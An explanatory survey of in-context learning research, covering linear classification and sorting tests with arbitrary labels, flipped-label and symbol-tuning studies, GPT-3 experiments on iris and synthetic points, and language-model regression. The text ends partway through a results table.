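# In-context learning on simple algorithmic tasks: linear classification, sorting checks and other tests with labelled numbers

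## How labelled numbers in a prompt test for learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's language model GPT-3, made the term common. The prompts typically held 10 to 100 examples (a prompt with k examples is a "k-shot" prompt), and on most tasks GPT-3 did better with examples than with an instruction alone. A footnote in the paper leaves open whether the model learns new tasks from the prompt or only recognises patterns from its training.

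Tasks on plain numbers and strings can test whether a model learns from the examples in its prompt. An experimenter makes up a rule, labels some random inputs with it, and asks the model to label one more. Every query has an exact right answer, new queries are easy to generate, and the answers were probably not in the model's training data.

One such task is linear classification. The hidden rule multiplies each coordinate of a point by a fixed weight, adds up the results and labels the point by whether the sum exceeds a threshold: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N > t. (These weights belong to the rule and have nothing to do with the model's own.) The prompt contains neither the formula nor the threshold. With two coordinates it can be as short as this:

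```
64, 24 -> Foo
34, 41 -> Bar
71, 66 -> Foo
21, 56 -> Bar
30, 5 ->
```

The first four lines are the examples and the last is the query. Foo and Bar are the label words, and they are unrelated labels, meaning that nothing in the words hints at the rule. A sorting check looks much the same, but here the hidden rule is whether the numbers stand in ascending order:

```
4, 9, 17, 23, 31 -> True
12, 5, 28, 19, 40 -> False
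2, 8, 11, 36, 35 -> False
7, 13, 20, 26, 44 -> True
3, 15, 14, 29, 38 ->
```

### Reading off the answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Out of One, Many* (2022), a study of GPT-3 as a tool for social science, gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. Changing "come" to "eat" reverses the two. After the arrow that ends a test prompt, a model that has picked up the format assigns much of the probability to the label words.

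Suppose a model gives Foo a probability of 0.30 and Bar 0.20, and spreads the rest over other tokens. The usual method with older models compares only the two label words and records Foo as the answer. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, also measure the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. If Foo is right, the margin here is ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.4. A margin of 2 means the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one.

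The alternative is to let the model generate text and then search that text for a label. This is often the only option because many commercial interfaces hide the probabilities, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The search, however, adds noise. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, ranks answers by likelihood for models with public weights and uses generated text for the rest. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), likelihood scoring is more common for models that have only been pretrained, while matching generated answers is standard for models with further training.

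Scoring a model by token probability can give a very different result from scoring its generated answer. On a cybersecurity test in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by token probability and 45.7% by generated answer, while Qwen3.6 rose from 59.2% to 85.9%. A GPT-3 score from 2022 and a chat model's score from 2026 may therefore differ partly because of the scoring method. Guessing gives 50% when a model must choose between two words, but a model that writes free text can answer with neither word and score below that. Free text also lets a model reason in writing before it answers, so the test differs from one that allows only a single forward pass to predict the next token.

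### One query worked through

The rule behind the first prompt is Foo if 2a − b exceeds 50, where a and b are the two coordinates.

| Point | 2a − b | Label under the rule | Distance from the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| (64, 24) | 104 | Foo | 38.9 |
| (34, 41) | 27 | Bar | 36.2 |
| (71, 66) | 76 | Foo | 73.5 |
| (21, 56) | −14 | Bar | 51.8 |
| (30, 5), the query | 55 | Foo | 0 |

The right answer is Foo, by a narrow margin. The nearest-neighbour method, which gives a query the label of the closest example, answers Bar because the closest example is (34, 41). The query therefore appears to distinguish a model that has found the rule from one that has only copied the label of the closest example.

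The four examples fit more than one rule. "Foo if a exceeds 50" fits all four but labels the query Bar, as does any other cutoff on a from 34 up to just under 64. More complex methods can make the same mistake. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that chooses the line with the widest gap between the two classes, settles here on 6a − b = 261.5. The query scores 175, so it is labelled Bar. A competent learner that saw only these four points would get the query wrong, so a single wrong answer from a language model does not show that it failed to learn.

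Adding examples can rule out some explanations but make others harder to tell apart. Adding (45, 60), labelled Bar, and (40, 10), labelled Foo, rules out any cutoff on *a* alone, since 40 now goes with Foo and 45 with Bar. But (40, 10) is also the query's nearest neighbour, so copying its label gives Foo too, and a right answer no longer distinguishes rule learning from copying. Experimenters therefore need many queries, and they learn most from those for which the candidate explanations predict different answers.

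### Ways to beat chance

Rule learning here means working out from the examples a mapping that the model could not have known beforehand. A model can also score above 50% in other ways. In task recognition, it uses the examples only to identify which familiar task it faces. It can also go by similarity, giving the query the label of whichever examples look most like it. Or it can use a shortcut, a simpler rule that agrees with the true one often enough to score well.

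A model can score well by using a shortcut instead of the rule. Suppose the rule is "2a − b exceeds 50" and a and b range evenly from 0 to 100. A model that ignored b and checked only whether a exceeds 50 would be right on about 87.5% of random queries, and a reader could easily conclude from that score that it had learned the rule.

Arbitrary weights guard against task recognition better than against the other two. Presumably no web page pairs Foo with 2a − b > 50, and if the experimenter draws new weights for each prompt, there is no specific rule to remember. A model may still recognise the kind of problem (points, two classes, probably a line between them), but it has to work out the position of the line from the examples. By contrast, sorted lists and the word "sorted" appear many times in every language model's training data, so a few examples labelled True and False may only point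 to a concept the model already has. If the labels are Foo and Bar instead, the model has to work out which one means "sorted", but this is still far less than learning what sorting is.

Tests on random strings of tokens suggest that models do something between recalling memorised text and purely following rules. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) gave the Pythia models patterns built from randomly chosen tokens, which the models are unlikely to have memorised. The models still followed the patterns, but they did worse when the tokens were rare. A true symbolic procedure would work equally well with any tokens.

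### Recognition and learning in earlier experiments

The suspicion that models only recognise tasks owes much to *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took 26 ordinary language datasets, such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, and replaced the labels in the prompt's 16 examples with random ones, so a review praising a film might be labelled "negative". They tested six models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, each with two ways of computing the answer. If the models were learning from the pairing of inputs and labels, accuracy should have collapsed, but it fell by 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases, and by 2.6 points on average in classification.

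Other changes to the examples lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from elsewhere lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the label words with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The models evidently got the type of text and the set of allowed answers from the examples, and the rest from pretraining. Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks at test time, if learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels in the prompt.

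That conclusion applies less well to numbers, and the paper notes that synthetic tasks may make more use of the true labels. A model can't know a made-up linear rule from pretraining, so it has to learn the rule from the labelled examples. If the labels are scrambled, accuracy has to drop to chance, and if it doesn't, something in the test is revealing the answer. Results also vary considerably around the paper's averages. For one dataset and model, random labels lowered scores by nearly 14 points.

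Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, then tried to measure recognition and learning separately (they call the second "task learning"). They ran 16 classification datasets on the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families under three conditions:

- Gold: natural label words, correctly assigned, so that both abilities can contribute.
- Random: natural label words assigned at random, which leaves only recognition.
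- Abstract: correct assignments, but with numbers, letters or symbols as labels and no description of the task, which leaves learning.

Recognizing the task required neither a large model nor many examples. With random labels and only 8 examples, the smallest GPT-3 model, at 350 million parameters, already beat guessing by about 10 points, and neither larger models nor more examples improved that score much. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra examples, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched the scores they got with gold labels. Scores with abstract labels rose more steeply for sentiment than for natural language inference, the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

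The abstract condition may require little learning, since a model that knows praise from complaint has only to discover that 1 stands for praise. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might map the examples back onto concepts from pretraining, which could be called an advanced form of recognition. Gao and Gao recently showed how this works inside three models of three to four billion parameters. At each label word in the prompt, the model stores the class of the sentence before it. When the query arrives, the model computes the query's class, finds the stored classes that match and copies their labels. This lookup relies on classes (animals or food, pleasant or unpleasant) that the model can already compute. A sorting check could work in the same way, but a linear rule with arbitrary weights could not, unless the model first built the class from the examples. The 2023 finding about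 size is also out of date, at least for easy categories, since the parts of this mechanism appear in models as small as 0.6 billion parameters.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) later tested the split in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. They scored each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, on whether it pushed the output towards the label words as a group or towards the correct label. Removing the top 3% of the first kind from Llama3-8B cut the share of answers that were label words from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of the second kind lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of label-word answers by only about 10%.

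So the two functions can be separated inside the model. But Yang and colleagues use "recognition" more narrowly than Pan and colleagues, who included both knowing the task and applying prior knowledge to it. Yang and colleagues mean only knowing which words serve as labels. They count picking the right label as learning, even when the model could judge the film review without any examples. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

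### What a fair test needs

A test first needs balanced classes, because a model that always gives the same answer scores whatever share of the queries has that answer. Five different numbers in random order are ascending once in 120 times, so on random lists always answering "False" is right more than 99% of the time. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) balance the examples in their linear task by showing k points above the threshold and k below. Varying which word stands for which class also helps, since a model may give one label word more often whatever the query. Pan and colleagues noticed that even the label "0" tends to have a negative meaning, and drew a new assignment of labels to classes for every prompt.

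Classical methods should get the same examples and queries as the language model, because their scores show how much can be learned from the examples. If a support vector machine gets only 70% from a given set of examples, a score of 70% is not evidence that the language model learned poorly. If the language model matches the score of nearest neighbour and makes the same mistakes, the results give no evidence that it uses anything beyond the similarity between queries and examples.

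Scores also vary by luck. For a score s (as a fraction) on n independent queries, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as √(s(1 − s)/n) and the 95% interval as s ± 1.96 standard errors. Guessing between two labels on 100 queries gives an expected score of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, so any score between about 40% and 60% is compatible with guessing. Halving the width of that interval takes 400 queries. When two methods answer the same queries, Miller recommends comparing them query by query, which usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference than comparing their averages.

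The formula assumes that the queries are independent, but a hundred queries that share one set of examples are not. If those examples are misleading, as the four points above are, they can cause errors on many queries at once. On one reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that the standard error that accounted for this was about three times the naive one. Wei and colleagues used 100 queries per dataset to save money, but drew a different set of examples for each query.

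## GPT-3 on iris measurements and two-dimensional points

In 2022 an experimenter ran several tests of whether GPT-3 could fit a numerical rule to data given only in its prompt, and posted the results online. The datasets had to be small because a prompt could hold at most 2,048 tokens. The experimenter set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so that GPT-3 always returned its most probable continuation.

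The first dataset was the iris data that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. It contains four petal and sepal measurements for each of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. Because GPT-3 might have memorised one of the many copies online, the experimenter replaced every measurement x with 14x + 6, rounded to a whole number. A flower measuring 5.5, 2.4, 3.7 and 1.0 centimetres became the line `Input = 83, 40, 58, 20, output = 1`, where 1 stands for the species. Each prompt held 75 such lines as examples, followed by a query for one of the other 75 flowers with the output left blank. The experimenter averaged the results over five random splits.

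| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (350 million parameters) | 89.86% |
| GPT-3 Babbage (1.3 billion) | 93.06% |
| GPT-3 Curie (6.7 billion) | 95.20% |
| GPT-3 Davinci (175 billion) | 95.73% |
| kNN, with the five closest examples | 95.73% |
| Logistic regression | 96.26% |

Random guessing among the three species would be about 33% accurate. Over the 375 answers, Davinci made 16 errors and logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, made 14. But iris is an easy dataset, and two classical methods that work quite differently score almost the same on it. We therefore can't tell from Davinci's score which of them it resembles, if either.

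### The leakage objection

One reader asked whether GPT-3 could reproduce parts of the dataset from memory. The experimenter thought this unlikely for the rescaled numbers but ran some checks. Given an introduction to Fisher's data and the first few rescaled rows, GPT-3 generated more than 200 further rows. None matched a later row of the real data, and many looked nothing like iris measurements. In another prompt, the only examples of one species were flowers with unusually low first measurements. GPT-3 continued with low first measurements, as expected if it was following the prompt rather than recalling the dataset.

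Neither check is conclusive. The experimenter pointed out that a model that sees enough rows can learn their distribution and produce similar ones without having memorised anything, so generated rows are hard to interpret. In a third, more direct check, the experimenter multiplied each of the four measurements by its own random factor and added its own random shift. The accuracy hardly changed, even though memorised rows would be of little use for the altered numbers.

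Memorisation was still a reasonable worry. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) found in *Elephants Never Forget* that GPT-4 could reproduce the entire iris dataset. Small changes to the digits and other reformatting lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by an average of 6 percentage points on datasets the models had memorised, but made no difference on new ones. Researchers still check for memorisation. For example, the experiments in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) begin with a probe for it.

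### Nine arrangements of points

Made-up data avoids the problem. The experimenter drew two-dimensional points from nine arrangements of two classes, some realistic and some deliberately awkward, and took three random samples from each arrangement. Each sample had 50 examples and 30 queries.

Besides kNN and logistic regression, the comparison included a crude text-matching method. It reduces every number to its tens digit, and each example then votes for its own label wherever its digits match the query's. The table divides the nine arrangements into those where logistic regression scored above 75% and those where it scored near or below chance.

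| Method | All nine | Four where logistic regression works | Five where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 81.78% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Davinci | 75.93% | 76.1% | 75.8% |
| Ada | 73.70% | 71.1% | 75.8% |
| Text matching | 67.03% | 67.8% | 66.4% |
| Logistic regression | 62.34% | 82.2% | 46.4% |

Davinci's lead of more than 13 points over logistic regression comes entirely from the last column. Logistic regression classifies a point by the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, so its decision boundary is always a straight line. One of the arrangements was XOR, in which each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. For example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) might be negative, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) positive. The first pair requires b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. The second pair requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy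 both requirements. On XOR, logistic regression scored 47.78%, Davinci 70% and kNN 90%.

Davinci did equally well whether or not the boundary between classes was straight, which suggests that it was not simply fitting a line. This is weak evidence that it used a method based on similarity, but it did clearly worse than kNN overall.

The samples are too small for finer conclusions. A score of 76% on 90 queries has a 95% interval of about 9 points either way, and the true uncertainty is larger because each set of 30 queries shares its examples. Davinci beat Ada by 18 correct answers out of 810 despite being 500 times larger, and Ada did better on XOR, with 84.44%. The tests show that GPT-3 could classify new points well above chance, but not whether size helped or what method the model used.

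### Letters in place of digits

To test whether GPT-3 was treating the inputs as numbers or only as strings of symbols, the experimenter replaced each digit with a fixed, randomly chosen letter (0 became d, 1 became a, 9 became x) and ran Davinci on the nine arrangements again. Its average fell from 75.93% to about 59%, or to 62% with spaces between the letters. It dropped to chance on XOR but still scored more than 83% on the easiest arrangement.

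When letters replace the digits, two numbers with the same tens digit still start with the same letter, so a model can match them. But the letters don't show the order of the digits, which a model needs to tell that 39 and 40 are close. The text-matching method never uses that order, so it would score about 67% with either digits or letters. Davinci scored below that with letters and well above it with digits, so it probably used something about the size of the numbers.

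It is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from a sense of number, because strings of random letters are also less familiar than numbers, and GPT-3 may divide them into tokens differently. Niu and colleagues later found that rare tokens alone make models worse at following a pattern. Swapping the digits among themselves, for example by writing 7 for every 3, would have been a cleaner test because it hides the order but keeps the familiar symbols.

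### Predicting a number instead of a label

The experimenter also tried regression, in which the answer is a number. In one trial, the experimenter gave GPT-3 15 points from the line y = −22x + 45 with heavy random noise (standard deviation 100). Its predictions followed the line well, including at two points outside the range of the examples. For y = 24x + 95, the examples covered only x values between 30 and 70, and GPT-3 extrapolated reasonably, though less accurately further out. It predicted one quadratic curve well both inside and outside the range of the examples, but predicted another badly outside it.

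There were only a few such trials, and the post shows them as plots, without error figures. They still bear on which method GPT-3 uses, because a nearest-neighbour method predicts an average of outputs it has already seen and so can't continue a sloping line past the last example.

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, tested regression on a larger scale. They gave 12 pretrained language models 50 examples of a function and asked for one more output, and repeated this 100 times with fresh data. In one task the output depended on one of three inputs, multiplied by a random weight between 0 and 100. The average errors were:

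| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Gradient boosting and random forests are standard methods that combine many decision trees. An error of 0.12 is about as low as possible here because the researchers rounded the inputs to two decimals. Rounding shifts each input by 0.0025 on average, which alone produces an error of about 0.125 with a typical weight of 50. Claude 3 Opus therefore estimated the weight almost exactly and presumably ignored the two irrelevant inputs.

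The models also did well on curves. They did poorly on functions computed by random neural networks, though they generally still beat simple guesses such as the average output. They also beat the simple guesses in a variant where the inputs were letters that each stood for a hidden number.

To test whether the models were just running a good version of kNN, Vacareanu and colleagues then compared them with 70 variants that differed in the number of neighbours, their weighting and the measure of distance. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet beat all 70 on every dataset. This is much better evidence against plain nearest neighbour than anything in the GPT-3 tests, though it doesn't identify the method the models use.

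*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen-3 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on random functions drawn from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Because the researchers knew the distribution, they could calculate the best possible prediction from any set of examples. The models came close to that standard as the number of examples grew, and their errors were much lower than those from copying the output of the nearest example.

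Akata and colleagues conclude that the models do more than recall earlier parts of the prompt. That seems right, but the models could still be relying on similarity between inputs. The ideal prediction is a weighted sum of the outputs in the examples, and the weights depend on how close each input is to the query and to the other inputs. A model could get close to this prediction by combining the outputs of many neighbouring examples with suitable weights.

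GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did less well when *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) tested it on a linear function of ten variables. With normally distributed inputs, its average error was 0.92 with 10 examples and 0.93 with 500, against 1.53 for always predicting the average. Linear regression reached 0.08, though it had the advantage of training on 4,000 examples. Still, 500 examples are more than enough to determine ten weights, and GPT-4o-mini did no better with 500 than with 10. Its answers also depended on details that should not matter. Renaming the variables from "X0" to "First_Variable" and so on changed its error by 82% in one setting, and reversing the order of the examples changed it by up to 34% with normally distributed inputs.

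### Learning or retrieval

A good prediction can come from the examples in the prompt or from what the model learned in training. To guard against the second possibility, Vacareanu and colleagues invented new functions. For well-known benchmark functions, they also tested whether naming the benchmark in the prompt improved the answers, and found no significant difference.

In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) objected that the functions were either famous or easy to approximate with common formulas. Their example was a wavy function that roughly follows a straight line. The objection looks weak on this point. In the original paper the function is y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100), with x between 0 and 100. The line y = x is not a close approximation, as it misses the function by as much as 13. If the language models had only found the line, linear regression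 should have done at least as well, but eight of the ten best methods on this function were language models.

Nafar and colleagues' own experiments are more informative. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 on realistic datasets about Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programmes, insurance costs in the United States and used-car prices. Each prompt had three versions. One used the true variable names, another used neutral names such as "Feature 1", and a third kept the true names but replaced the example outputs with random numbers.

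Random outputs gave the worst predictions, and more examples made them worse. The models were evidently using the outputs, unlike in Min and colleagues' language tasks, where random labels did little harm. True names helped most with 10 examples, and by 100 examples the advantage had mostly gone. Nafar and colleagues therefore place in-context learning on a spectrum between learning and retrieval, with more examples moving a model towards learning. They also suspect that the models had memorised some of the numbers, but their evidence is indirect: extra variables improved predictions made without the names by more than the variables' importance justified.

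Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, found the same pattern in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 20 scientific datasets. They measured accuracy by R², on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. True variable names raised the median R² by 0.34 with five examples but by only 0.04 with 100. The models did comparably well on the six datasets released after their training data ended, so memorised datasets can't explain the results.

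In real data, the names and the examples support the same predictions, so Ma and colleagues built tasks that separate their effects. In one task, the models predicted how much a beam bends, which depends much more on its depth than on its width. Depth and width were equal in all five examples, so the examples gave no evidence of which mattered more. The models' predictions depended more on the input named "depth", and they reversed when the researchers swapped the names. With neutral names, the predictions favored neither input.

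The researchers then replaced examples with ones that contradicted the names. On a scale from +1 (following the names) to −1 (following the contradicting examples), the median score fell from 0.89 to −0.24 when all five examples contradicted the names. With neutral names, the same five examples gave a median of −0.86. Prior knowledge therefore slowed learning but did not prevent it, much as in Bayesian statistics, where evidence gradually outweighs a prior belief. The influence of names varied greatly between models. It was strong for Gemini 3 Flash and almost absent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

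Examples can also draw a model away from correct knowledge. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, gave GPT-5.2 problems that it could solve with a standard scientific formula, then added ten examples generated by the same formula. In all five fields, the model used the formula less often and fitted the examples more often. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.7% in economics but rose from 55.3% to 68.7% in geoscience, where the model had often misapplied the formula.

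Jang and colleagues identified the method from the model's written reasoning, which does not always show how a model reached its answer. In one of Vacareanu and colleagues' trials, Claude 3 Opus wrote out a formula that comes to 4,070.70 but gave the result as 436.60, close to the true answer of 434.54. But Jang and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the answer from the formula and the answer from fitting the examples, and found the same shift.

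## Linear thresholds in sixteen dimensions with meaningless labels

Label words can bring prior knowledge into a prompt, just as variable names do. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues removed that knowledge from the labels, or made it conflict with the examples, and compared large and small models. They also tested some of the models on a task with almost no language, in which lists of up to 64 numbers were labelled Foo or Bar by a linear threshold. The paper presents both sets of results as signs that larger models learn better from examples, but the evidence is much stronger for the language tasks than for the numerical one.

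### Regular, unrelated and flipped labels

The language tasks were seven classification datasets, including film-review sentiment and hate speech. Wei and colleagues labelled the examples in three ways:

- Regular labels: a review that praises a film is "positive". A model can answer from what it knows about the word or from the examples, so a good score does not show which it used.
- Unrelated labels: the same review is "Foo", and the model has to find out from the examples which class that stands for.
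- Flipped labels: the review is "negative". Prior knowledge and the examples now support opposite answers, so the model's choice shows which had more influence.

Prompts normally held 16 examples per class. In the flipped test, the researchers raised the share of wrong labels from 0 to 100% but scored answers against the true labels, so a low score means the model followed the examples. A model that scores 80% with regular labels would score 20% if it followed fully flipped labels perfectly.

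Averaged over the datasets, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Google's PaLM models got as low as 31%. Small models lost little accuracy and often stayed at or above 50% even when every label was wrong. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, so the examples cancelled their prior knowledge without replacing it.

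The GPT-3 result complicates a claim about size, because the largest of those models has 175 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues count it as "small" because it behaves like the small ones, which is partly circular. They also did not know the sizes of OpenAI's later models. The three PaLM models (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) allow a cleaner comparison, since they had the same training data and procedure. Results also varied by dataset. Even small models followed the flipped labels when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, and the researchers could not explain why.

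With unrelated labels, small models again lost more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one text implies another, two smaller versions of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, scored around chance, while the largest, code-davinci-002, scored above 80%. Models nearly always followed unrelated labels more accurately than flipped ones. For one mid-sized model on film reviews, the difference was 74 points. In most cases, code-davinci-002 did about as well with digits, letters or the names of fruit as labels, including when the researchers swapped the labels within a pair.

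In a further check, the researchers replaced words in the inputs with other words from the same prompt, using a fixed substitution. When they replaced every word, even the largest models scored no better than chance on almost all datasets. So even with Foo and Bar as labels, a model still had to use what it had learned about language to classify the reviews, as in Pan and colleagues' abstract condition.

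### Flipped labels in newer models

Some much smaller models now follow flipped labels, at least on easy categories. Gao and Gao tested four Qwen3 models with 12 examples per prompt, on distinctions such as animals versus food. They measured the margin in favour of the label that the examples supported, and split it into R, which follows the examples, and P, which follows the meaning of the label words. The margin is R + P with regular labels and R − P with flipped labels.

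| Model size | R | P | Margin with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

At 8 billion parameters, the flipped label was nearly three times as probable as the true one. The influence of word meaning grew with model size, but the influence of the examples grew faster, so larger models followed the flipped labels.

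Other results are less favourable. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight examples. On film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones, so it followed the examples about half the time. The paper concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, citing an "override rate" of zero, but that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. The accuracies show that the model partly followed the flipped examples, and did so more as their number grew. On sentiment tasks, flipping the labels lowered accuracy by 5–10 points with one example and by more than 40 with eight. The prompts also told the model to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, which contradicts the flipped examples.

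However, more examples may not be enough. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) tested Llama and Falcon models with as many examples as the prompt could hold. When the labels contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining, performance levelled off before the models fully adopted the new rule, and extra instructions did not solve the problem. When nothing contradicted the new task, the same models could learn it. For example, they learned to tell two of the researchers apart by their private messages, which training could not have taught them.

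Whether a model learns flipped labels depends on the task as well as the model. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model adopted flipped labels for financial news only after many more examples than it needed to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than a billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks. There is probably no single model size at which the ability appears.

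### A theory of why larger models follow noisy labels

Shi, Wei and colleagues propose a mathematical explanation in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024). They analyse two tiny transformers, the type of neural network used in nearly all of these models. One has a single layer of simplified attention and predicts the output of a linear function. They measure its size by r, the number of directions in the input that its attention can use. After ideal training, the network keeps the r directions along which the inputs vary most.

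Suppose those r directions already contain everything relevant to the task. Enlarging the network to r′ directions then raises its expected squared error by approximately

(r′ − r)(S + σ²) / M,

where M is the number of examples in the prompt, S is the variance of the true output and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. With 16 examples, and S and σ² both equal to 1, each unnecessary direction adds 0.125 to the error. The larger network does worse because it picks up chance patterns in directions that have nothing to do with the answer. When those directions do matter, covering them is an advantage. The second network, which classifies inputs by a parity rule, has the same trade-off, with the number of attention heads as the measure of size.

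Shi and colleagues repeated the flipped-label test on Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters, with 1,000 prompts per dataset and five runs. The larger models again lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose, both before and after chat training.

The theory applies better to partly flipped labels than to fully flipped ones. A few wrong labels act like noise, but when every label is wrong, the examples follow a consistent rule. The first network's prediction is a weighted sum of the example labels, so reversing all of them reverses the prediction, whatever the network's size. In the second network, the optimal neurons come in mirrored pairs, and reversing all the labels leaves the prediction unchanged, again at any size. Neither network has prior knowledge of what a label word means, so the theory can't explain why a small language model keeps calling a positive review positive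 when every example's label is flipped.

### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Wei and colleagues also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version given instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. With unrelated labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the same-sized PaLM, though 23 points lower on the dataset of subjective and objective sentences. With fully flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps a model learn what arbitrary labels stand for, but increases its reliance on the meaning of ordinary label words even more.

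Later research supports the second half of that conclusion, with an exception. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on tasks that require adjusting to new information in the prompt, such as predicting one person's opinions. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. In Qwen3-4B, however, Gao and Gao found that instruction tuning multiplied the influence of both examples and word meaning by about 2.5. The margin with flipped labels rose slightly, from 0.35 to 0.55.

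If ordinary label words let a model ignore the examples, one remedy is to train it with meaningless labels. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on 22 language datasets, removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols from a set of about 30,000. They tested it on 11 new datasets, with four examples per class and symbols it had not seen, where guessing would score 42.4%.

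| Flan-PaLM size | Before symbol tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 50.5% | 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 58.1% | 63.6% |

These scores are for prompts with neither instructions nor meaningful labels. When the prompts had both, symbol tuning lowered the smallest model's score from 63.9% to 57.6%, perhaps because it had overwritten some of what the model knew. On flipped labels, symbol tuning added 26.5 to 34 points, but the models still did not do significantly better than chance on average. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar result on a navigation task with "yes" and "no" reversed, where prompting alone did badly and fine-tuning on prompts that contained examples did much better.

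Symbol tuning also improved performance on number and string tasks, although its training data contained only language tasks. On a set of list problems, such as removing the last element, accuracy rose by 18.2 points in the smallest model and 3.6 in the largest. On rules for binary strings, such as swapping 0s and 1s, the gains were 15.3 and 4.7 points. Training a model to rely on examples apparently carries over to other kinds of rules.

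### The linear task

For their test on numbers, Wei and colleagues generated every prompt from scratch. The procedure for points with N coordinates and k examples per class has four steps:

1. Draw a random weight for each coordinate, which gives a list of weights a.
2. Draw a random point p, called the pivot. Its weighted sum, t = a₁p₁ + … + a_N p_N, becomes the threshold.
3. Draw k random points whose weighted sum exceeds t and k whose weighted sum does not. These are the examples.
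4. Draw one more random point as the query. The right answer depends on which side of t its weighted sum falls.

The coordinates were whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the main test, N and k were both 16, so a prompt consisted of 32 lines, each with 16 numbers followed by Foo or Bar, and then the query. Each of the 100 queries had its own weights, pivot and examples.

The largest Codex model beat chance by 19 points, which puts it at 69%. The smaller Codex models beat chance by at most 9 points. Results at other dimensions varied by model family:

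| Models | Highest dimension tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Codex | 64 | Above chance up to 64 dimensions |
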